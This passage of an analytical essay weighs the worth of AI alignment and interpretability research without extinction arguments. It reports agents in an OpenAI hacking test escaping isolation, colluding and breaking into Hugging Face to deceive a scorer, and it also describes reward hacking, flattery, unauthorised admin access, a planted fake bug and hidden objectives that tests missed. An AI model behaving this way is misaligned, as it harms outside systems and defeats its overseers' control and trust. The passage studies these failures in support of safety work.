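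The natural objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses should not drive decisions, because anyone can invent a threat large enough to make up for its implausibility. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his story, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Yudkowsky's own case doesn't depend on this reasoning, because he thinks extinction is likely.

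A 0.1% chance of extinction per decade is not tiny in this sense, and people buy insurance against less likely events. But what matters to a funder is the chance that the research prevents extinction, which is much smaller. A year of the invented programme has a one-in-10-million chance of doing so if the risk is 0.1% a decade, and only a one-in-100,000 chance even if the risk is 10%.

The example is partly protected against the mugger because it counts only the 8 billion people alive now, so the loss cannot grow to suit the story. An invented scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance per decade adds only $1,600 a year to the sum. The mugging becomes much more dangerous when the loss includes trillions of people who might live in the far future, since that number has no obvious limit.

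Another response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, say one in a million. But then the result depends on how a funder divides up the spending. A funder who judged ten thousand small projects one at a time could reject them all for falling below the cutoff, even if together they would make a large difference.

The objection is stronger when it is about knowledge. A government that inspects the wiring in millions of homes can count the fires and measure what inspections achieve. Nobody can do this with extinction. The reduction of one thousandth in the example is a guess, and no experiment could distinguish it from one millionth. At one millionth, the extinction term for a believer who puts the risk at 10% drops from $160 billion to $160 million, well below the cost. A doubter can therefore reasonably give the term less weight than its calculated value. They should be just as strict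 about the 2% cut in ordinary harms, although in time researchers can check that figure against real incidents.

### Estimates that leave out the far future

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid. He estimates that the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

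He then values each life at about $10 million, as American regulators do. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk can be justified, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is around $300 billion a year, hundreds of times the cost of the invented programme.

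Jones's method can still apply to doubters. At a 0.1% chance of extinction over a decade, removing the whole risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, or $1,000 a year, which comes to $340 billion a year for about 340 million people. If the spending removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth $340 million a year. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the probability of extinction as on what the money can achieve. The comparison with Covid is weakest on this second point, because officials could see deaths rise and fall as people stayed at home or went out. Jones's 1% also covers anything that reduces the risk, and alignment research might be able to use only a small part of it.

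Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a related argument about governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the far future, have argued for spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley object that if trillions of future lives are at stake, this argument implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for a slightly better chance of survival, and a democratic government could not impose those sacrifices on its voters.

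They think governments don't need the argument anyway. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for roads and pollution, counts the deaths of living citizens and supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each.

A reader who cares only about people now alive can still give extinction a large weight in a cost-benefit analysis. This removes one common reason for rejecting extinction arguments, which is that they seem to require strange views about people who don't exist yet. But the analysis also needs a probability of extinction and an estimate of what the spending would achieve, and doubters reject the usual values for both.

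### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people who worry about the harms AI does now and people who worry about what it may do later were wasting opportunities to work together. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a decision without settling the principles behind it. For example, judges who disagree about why a law is just can still agree on how to apply it. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups support the same AI policies without first resolving their disagreement about principles.

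The doubter and the believer add up different terms in the formula, but both get a total above zero, so they can jointly ask for a research fund without first persuading each other about extinction.

Such an agreement depends on the party with weaker reasons to keep it, though. If companies start to do most of the ordinary work themselves, the doubter's total may turn negative while the believer's hardly changes, giving the doubter good reason to leave. The two may also disagree about which projects to fund. If they had $1 billion to divide between preventing misuse and supervising a future superintelligence, they would have to return to the question they had agreed to leave open. The approach works best for decisions that serve both sides whatever the answer, such as paying for laboratories and computing time that researchers on either problem could use.

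### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the fourth round of a survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016 among people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before the incidents and resignations of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

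AI Impacts found that the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016, when the series began, to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example, stayed at 5%. The median answer to a different question, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while support for more research rose by only two points.

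So support for the research and fear of extinction have not moved together, which is what one would expect if many researchers wanted the work for other reasons. Their other answers fit this explanation. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% said the same of dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, medians are a crude guide to why individuals answered as they did, and people tend to give round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small change of opinion can double a median or leave it unchanged.

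These researchers are not typical doubters either. A 5% chance spread over a century would be about 0.5% a decade, which is enough to make extinction the largest term in the example. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

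In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about AI are due to misunderstanding, and 55% answered "largely" or "almost entirely". This is closer to the doubter's attitude, but AI Impacts asked different respondents about research priorities, so we can't count how many people hold both views. Because it assigned the questions at random, though, each percentage is an estimate for the whole group. If 70% want more research and 55% attribute the concerns to misunderstanding, then roughly 25% or more must hold both views. Some of them may believe the extinction claims but think the public fears extinction for the wrong reasons.

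People can support more safety research without wanting to slow AI down. In the latest round, 34% said a slower pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a faster pace and 29% said the current one. At least 38% of the group therefore appear to want more safety research without preferring a slowdown.

The answers about extinction also varied widely. A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since either would justify trying to reduce the risk enormously. That may be right about whether to act, but the two figures would still lead to very different budgets.

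### Criticism of the surveys

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that several AI researchers considered the 2023 survey biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival.

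The response rate is another concern. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in the latest round. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), one reader suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the survey. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023.

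Grace answers these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. She argues that the funders had little influence because money for this kind of work was easy to find, and much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias. She also compares her response rate with the 4% rate of the London survey that Karanam described.

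Her best evidence comes from the people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, so activists did not produce that result by volunteering in large numbers. But if people who have barely considered the matter give the same median as everyone else, the number may not reflect much thought by anyone. Dietterich said he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

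The finding about research priorities is more secure. Support was 72% among the tenth who replied, so it would have to be below 48% among everyone else for the majority to disappear. A gap of more than 24 points is possible but large. In a separate survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority. People can also judge whether their own field neglects a kind of research more easily than they can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

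Even so, "more" is vague. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents how much they would spend or what they would cut to pay for it, so the 72% could include both someone who wanted 10% more and someone who wanted ten times more. Dietterich, one of the survey's sharpest critics, also wants money for research. He proposes to "fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit", which would help replace the guesses in the formula with estimates.

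## Ask what alignment research is worth if extinction is set aside

The hypothetical research programme in the last section cut ordinary harms by 2%. Nobody has measured how much real alignment research reduces them, but there is evidence about how the faults it studies arise, what damage they have done and how far training can reduce them. None of this evidence depends on a view about extinction.

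### How training on a score goes wrong

A company wants its model to be helpful and honest, but no computer can measure either quality directly. So the company measures something else, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether users click a thumbs-up button. During training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Only the score affects this adjustment, so if an attempt scores well without serving the company's real goal, training still strengthens whatever the model did on that attempt.

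The fault depends on what the company measures. A score based on points or passed tests can lead to reward hacking, as with the boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race. A score based on human approval encourages flattery, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. If the score depends only on finishing the task, the model may learn to work around restrictions and do things nobody authorised.

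OpenAI found an example of this last fault in its training records. An agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself with software tools, had to publish a post on a test website with a particular timestamp. The website had no setting for the time. The agent explored, discovered administrator powers it was not supposed to have, and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar exploration more likely in future. OpenAI points out that acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts are hard to separate in training, because users sometimes want the agent to find a shortcut.

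Flattery by AI models has already reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users had posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the favorable results instead.

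OpenAI fixed the fault quickly and at its own expense, which suggests that companies don't need outside money to deal with an embarrassing product. But OpenAI had introduced the fault by giving users more of what they clicked on. Many customers enjoy praise, so a company has little reason to look for milder flattery that harms people slowly, and outside money may add more there.

A reward can also affect more than the feature it was meant for. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) describes a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that happened to score answers with creature metaphors higher. The habit spread into wider training data, and several versions of GPT-5 mentioned goblins and gremlins too often.

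Jan Betley and colleagues found a more worrying kind of spread in their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o and a model trained on secure code gave no such answers. The effect also disappeared when the users in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a security class, so the apparent deceit seems to have mattered more than the bad code. The 20% figure overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected the questions. On a wider set that they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

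Later that year, Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have the same effect. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks then sabotaged the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks prevented most of the spread to other bad behavior, though the model still cheated. Alignment research had produced a simple remedy for a fault that could affect any business that trains a model for a narrow job.

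### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case so far began with a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

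OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents stuck on hard tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service on 8 July. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The agents also got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

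OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

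According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, and Scientific American described the damage disclosed so far as limited. The known damage is tiny next to the $100 billion a year of ordinary harms in the invented example, and the case matters more as evidence of what agents can do when their training and their surroundings both go wrong.

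METR's evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the notes that a model writes as it works. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and many hoped to find out how it worked by breaking into Hugging Face.

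The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60. Only 21 expressed a wish to help the other agents. The belief behind this was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks.

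Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it counted as social engineering, though METR thinks this agent probably took part in the hacking. None alerted a human, and METR's search found at most six that considered it.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its account. Because the transcripts were so long, its investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and they did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

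### Containment or alignment

Many doubters think that ordinary security practice would have prevented the break-in. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* warns that inflated claims can hide how AI is changing security threats. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, a security executive, as saying that some of the access OpenAI had given the agents was entirely unnecessary. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, blamed a risk assessment that OpenAI made only once, at the start. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Alabi thinks a long task needs a new assessment each time the agent gains abilities.

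Much of the best evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym test, and they let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the software and instructions OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

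The case for an alignment failure rests on what happened in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that the model probed off-limits systems more often as the run went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Before OpenAI published its findings, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the key to the incident was probably that the trouble had begun while OpenAI was training a new model.

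Both readings can be true, because the break-in required both agents that would try it and barriers they could get through. Fixing either might have been enough in July, but it is harder to say which fix will keep working. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but the agents found unknown flaws, and better models will presumably find more. Barriers are also much less useful once an agent has a real job. A company can lock an agent in during a test, but to have it maintain software or answer email, the company must grant the access that a barrier would deny. The company's safety then depends partly on what the agent does with that access, which is an alignment question.

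The hundredfold improvement is also weaker evidence for the containment reading than it looks. Instructions to stay within bounds work by changing what a model does rather than by acting as a barrier, so their success shows that the model's behaviour matters. A hundredth of 700 agents is also still seven. Seven might have achieved far less than 700, since the attack depended on sharing discoveries, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time cannot count on that.

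The two readings imply different spending. If the problem is containment, the money should go to security engineers, monitoring and quicker responses to alarms. Little of that is research, and OpenAI can afford it. Congress might achieve more by making companies liable for such break-ins than by giving out grants. This reading also supports work on resilience, because website owners who fix flaws in their sites make them safer against both escaped agents and criminals.

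If the problem is alignment, someone has to find out why rewards for finishing tasks produced a habit of breaking rules, and whether new training removes the habit or only hides it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to answer questions after such incidents, such as whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would fix the cause. Outside funding is likely to make a large difference here, since a company gains little from paying someone to show that its remedy failed.

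A doubter could accept the alignment reading and still see no need for extra funding. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reports an argument that to sell good coding agents, companies had to stop models cheating on programming tests, and that they will patch each new form of reward hacking the same way. ndurner replies that a less obedient future model would hide its faults in this kind of cheating.

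Events in the months before the break-in support the reply. Companies can patch only the cheating they notice, and the agents used message boards from May to July before OpenAI's leaders understood the importance of this. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment, but they did not prevent the break-in.

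### What the published research is about

The Hugging Face case shows that alignment failures can do damage far short of extinction, but it doesn't show that researchers spend their time on such failures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the field's published work to see what it covers. They searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motive or applied only to one narrow use.

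They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From the most common to the rarest, the types are:

- Noise and outliers, where a model fails on messy or unusual data
- Lack of monitoring, where people can't see how a system works or what it is doing wrong
- System misspecification, where designers misunderstand what the system is for or make poor design choices
- Lack of control enforcement, where a system's goals don't match what people want
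- Unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
- Adversarial attacks, where someone designs inputs or training data to make a model fail
- Non-stationary distributions, where conditions change after training
- Undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that modify themselves or resist correction

Papers directly about existential risk make up only part of the last and smallest group. This is good evidence that most peer-reviewed safety research is about other things. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use it to argue that the field should welcome people who doubt the extinction claims. They also say that extinction risk deserves serious study.

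But the result depends heavily on which sources the review covered. It left out most preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the writing about extinction appears in these places, so the review probably undercounts it. The search also took place before companies were running thousands of AI agents.

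The review is less helpful to a doubter who wants to defend alignment research in particular. The word "robust" covers a lot of work such as classifying blurred images correctly, which is useful but isn't alignment research. The type closest to alignment, lack of control enforcement, comes fourth.

### What alignment research has achieved

Stronger evidence comes from work that measures a fault before and after treatment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this work themselves. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure:

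- Flattery, deception, invented facts and concealed uncertainty
- Reward hacking and power seeking
- Social bias and privacy violations
- Giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and obeying instructions hidden in material the model is reading

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. A separate program scored each method and rejected any that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

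For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the small model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Still, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour to run compared with $150 for a researcher.

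The agents themselves also did some reward hacking. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The paper reports none of these as successes, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In an early test on a much larger system, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed extra training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both figures cover only the ten faults.

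For a doubter, these results make the benefits of alignment research more believable and cheaper to obtain. They also weaken the case for outside funding of this work, because Anthropic can run the agents itself and has a product to improve. But the agents need a test to aim at, and somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can build a test for it. None of the ten faults involved hundreds of agents organising a break-in together. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's models picked up their bad habits. Outside money would probably add more if spent on new tests, and on checking whether gains survive further training, than on another method of reducing flattery.

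### Sorting the programmes

Two questions help a doubter decide which alignment research to support. Would the research be useful if models never got better than they are now? Would it be useful if models did work that people could no longer check? The answers in the table are judgements, and those in the second column are less certain.

| Programme | Useful if models stop improving now? | Useful if people can't check their work? |
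|---|---|---|
| Reducing faults that existing tests measure, such as flattery | Yes | Little, because people must be able to score the tests |
| Resisting jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Yes | Some |
| Finding and repairing impossible tasks and faulty scorers | Yes | Little |
| Teaching agents to stop or ask when a task is impossible | Yes | Yes, if the habit lasts |
| Explaining how bad habits spread during training | Yes | Yes |
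| Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they can't fully judge | Yes | Yes |
| AI control, which limits the damage a model could do even if it worked against its supervisors | Yes | Yes, while the limits hold |
| Mathematical theory about perfectly rational agents that can rewrite themselves | No | Perhaps |

The first three programmes are useful mainly for present systems, the next four serve both purposes, and the last is useful only if AI becomes too capable for humans to supervise.

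METR's investigation is a good reason to keep scalable oversight out of the last group, even though people often describe it as preparation for superintelligence. The agents at OpenAI weren't cleverer than the investigators, but they produced far too much text for three people to read in six days. The investigators had to rely on an AI model, and they sometimes took a while to catch its mistakes. Any company that uses thousands of agents will have the same problem, whether or not superintelligence arrives.

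The programmes that serve both purposes are usually the best choice for a doubter with money to give. The first three have surer benefits, but companies already have commercial reasons to fund much of that work. By contrast, explaining how bad habits spread helps every company that trains models, including those that didn't fund the research, so each has a reason to let others pay.

Support for the last programme depends almost entirely on the probabilities that the doubter and the believer dispute. The doubter in the earlier table, who gave an AI takeover a 1.6% chance by the end of 2036, could reasonably fund a little of the theory because it has few commercial buyers, but someone who puts the chance at zero should leave the funding to the believers.

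## Ask what interpretability research is worth if extinction is set aside

Most tests of an AI model check only what it writes or does, so a model that recognises a test can pass by behaving well during it. Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside the model and might catch this, which would be useful whether or not AI poses an extinction risk. But a doubter needs to know how often the tools work and whether a cheaper test would find the same problems.

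### How the main methods work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation encodes what the model has computed so far, such as the language of a passage or a rhyme for the end of a line, in a form that nobody designed.

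A probe is the simplest tool for reading activations. To build one, a researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the activation for each. A linear probe then computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the activation, and training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups. The output is one number, which says how strongly the property seems to be present. Probes are cheap, but each one answers only the question that somebody thought to ask. A probe may also pick up information that the model stores and never uses.

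Sparse autoencoders don't need a question in advance. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explains the problem they address. Researchers at Anthropic had hoped to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but most neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of them, because the model packs in more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

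*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, or feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Training penalises both inaccurate sums and sums with many active features. People or another AI model then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

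Circuit tracing produces a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular answer and the steps that connect them. When a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation there would change the model's final activations at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by this average, then applying the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never does.

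A label or a list of words is only a guess about what the model is computing. To test the guess, researchers change the activation and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant" and left the rest of the activation alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal first, and that the answer didn't change just because the spider direction contained a bit of "8".

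Over 50 prompts of this kind, the swap gave the predicted answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that the lens often finds a step the model uses. It also means an investigator who trusts every reading will sometimes be wrong.

### Finding faults before release

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

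Gurnee and colleagues later did something similar with one well-known test. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. They ran six versions of the story 30 times each. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs and wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of them. When they removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7%.

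The 7% and 8% figures don't predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because customers don't run it with parts of its activations removed. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. But the experiment showed that the model's perfect score on the original test depended partly on recognising that it was a test. A company that relied on that score would have been too confident in the model, which matters when the model handles a customer's email as well as for human survival.

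Other cases provide weaker support for the tools. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. That might help a reviewer who has time to read only a few of thousands of transcripts. But comparing the code before and after would also have exposed the trick. Similarly, METR used the notes written by the agents that broke into Hugging Face to work out their motives, without looking inside the models.

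### Auditing for hidden objectives

In 2025, Anthropic also ran an auditing exercise in which, as Amodei describes it, one team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise showed that the tools can help an investigation, though the teams that used them might have succeeded without them.

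The planted objective concerned reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training. The model had learned that these graders had fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It had also learned to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues returned to this model in 2026 with the Jacobian lens. They gave it questions about itself, requests that touched on the biases, and unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler tool, showed neither word even for the model with the hidden objective.

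This is an impressive result for a tool that uses so little compute, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An investigator who didn't might have skipped over "reward" and "bias" in a list that also included "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

They also examined the model from Anthropic's study of how cheating on programming tasks spreads to other bad behaviour. When someone asked it for ordinary code to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answer. Some of this signal remained after safety training made the model behave well in chat. But the lens found nothing on prompts that didn't involve code, so an auditor who asked only general questions would have passed the model.

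### Explaining decisions to regulators and patients

A bank that turns down a mortgage application may be legally required to tell the applicant why. Amodei says this requirement prevents lenders from using AI for some decisions. A patient might also want to know why an AI system recommended one treatment over another.

Asking a model why it made a decision may not reveal the real reason. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected and let it continue. In 88% of cases, the model produced an argument for that option. The lens meanwhile showed a strong "BUT", an objection that didn't appear in the text. A lender that relayed such an argument would be giving the applicant a justification written after the decision.

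An internal explanation has to establish which facts affected the decision, and a fact can be present in the activations without affecting it. In another experiment, the researchers used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both tasks, and only the swap revealed that continuing the passage didn't depend on it.

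A bank could use the same kind of swap to ask whether an applicant's ethnicity influenced a loan. It is often easier to change a detail on the application form and run the model again. The internal method is more useful when the form never states the fact and the model infers it from other details, as it inferred the language. But an experiment on eight passages falls far short of evidence that a court or a hospital could use.

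### Scientific discovery

AI models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists find hard to understand. Amodei points out that a correct prediction may teach biologists little, and cites recent research in which interpretability helped to explain the patterns. The new lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise a protein's function from its raw sequence, but this doesn't establish that the model had learned anything biologists didn't already know.

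The more developed scientific use so far is in the study of minds. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes, and that routine work doesn't need this broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in a language model, using 11 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model simply continued a passage, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and in one case the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

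They compare this with blindsight, in which people who have lost part of their visual field can guess where an object is without being aware of seeing it. Researchers can change the information in the model and repeat the test, which is much harder to do in a brain. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has experiences, and the researchers take no position on that.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic had invited their comments, as it explains in its *External commentary* on the paper, and changed the paper partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't replace replication by another laboratory.

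### Where the tools have done badly

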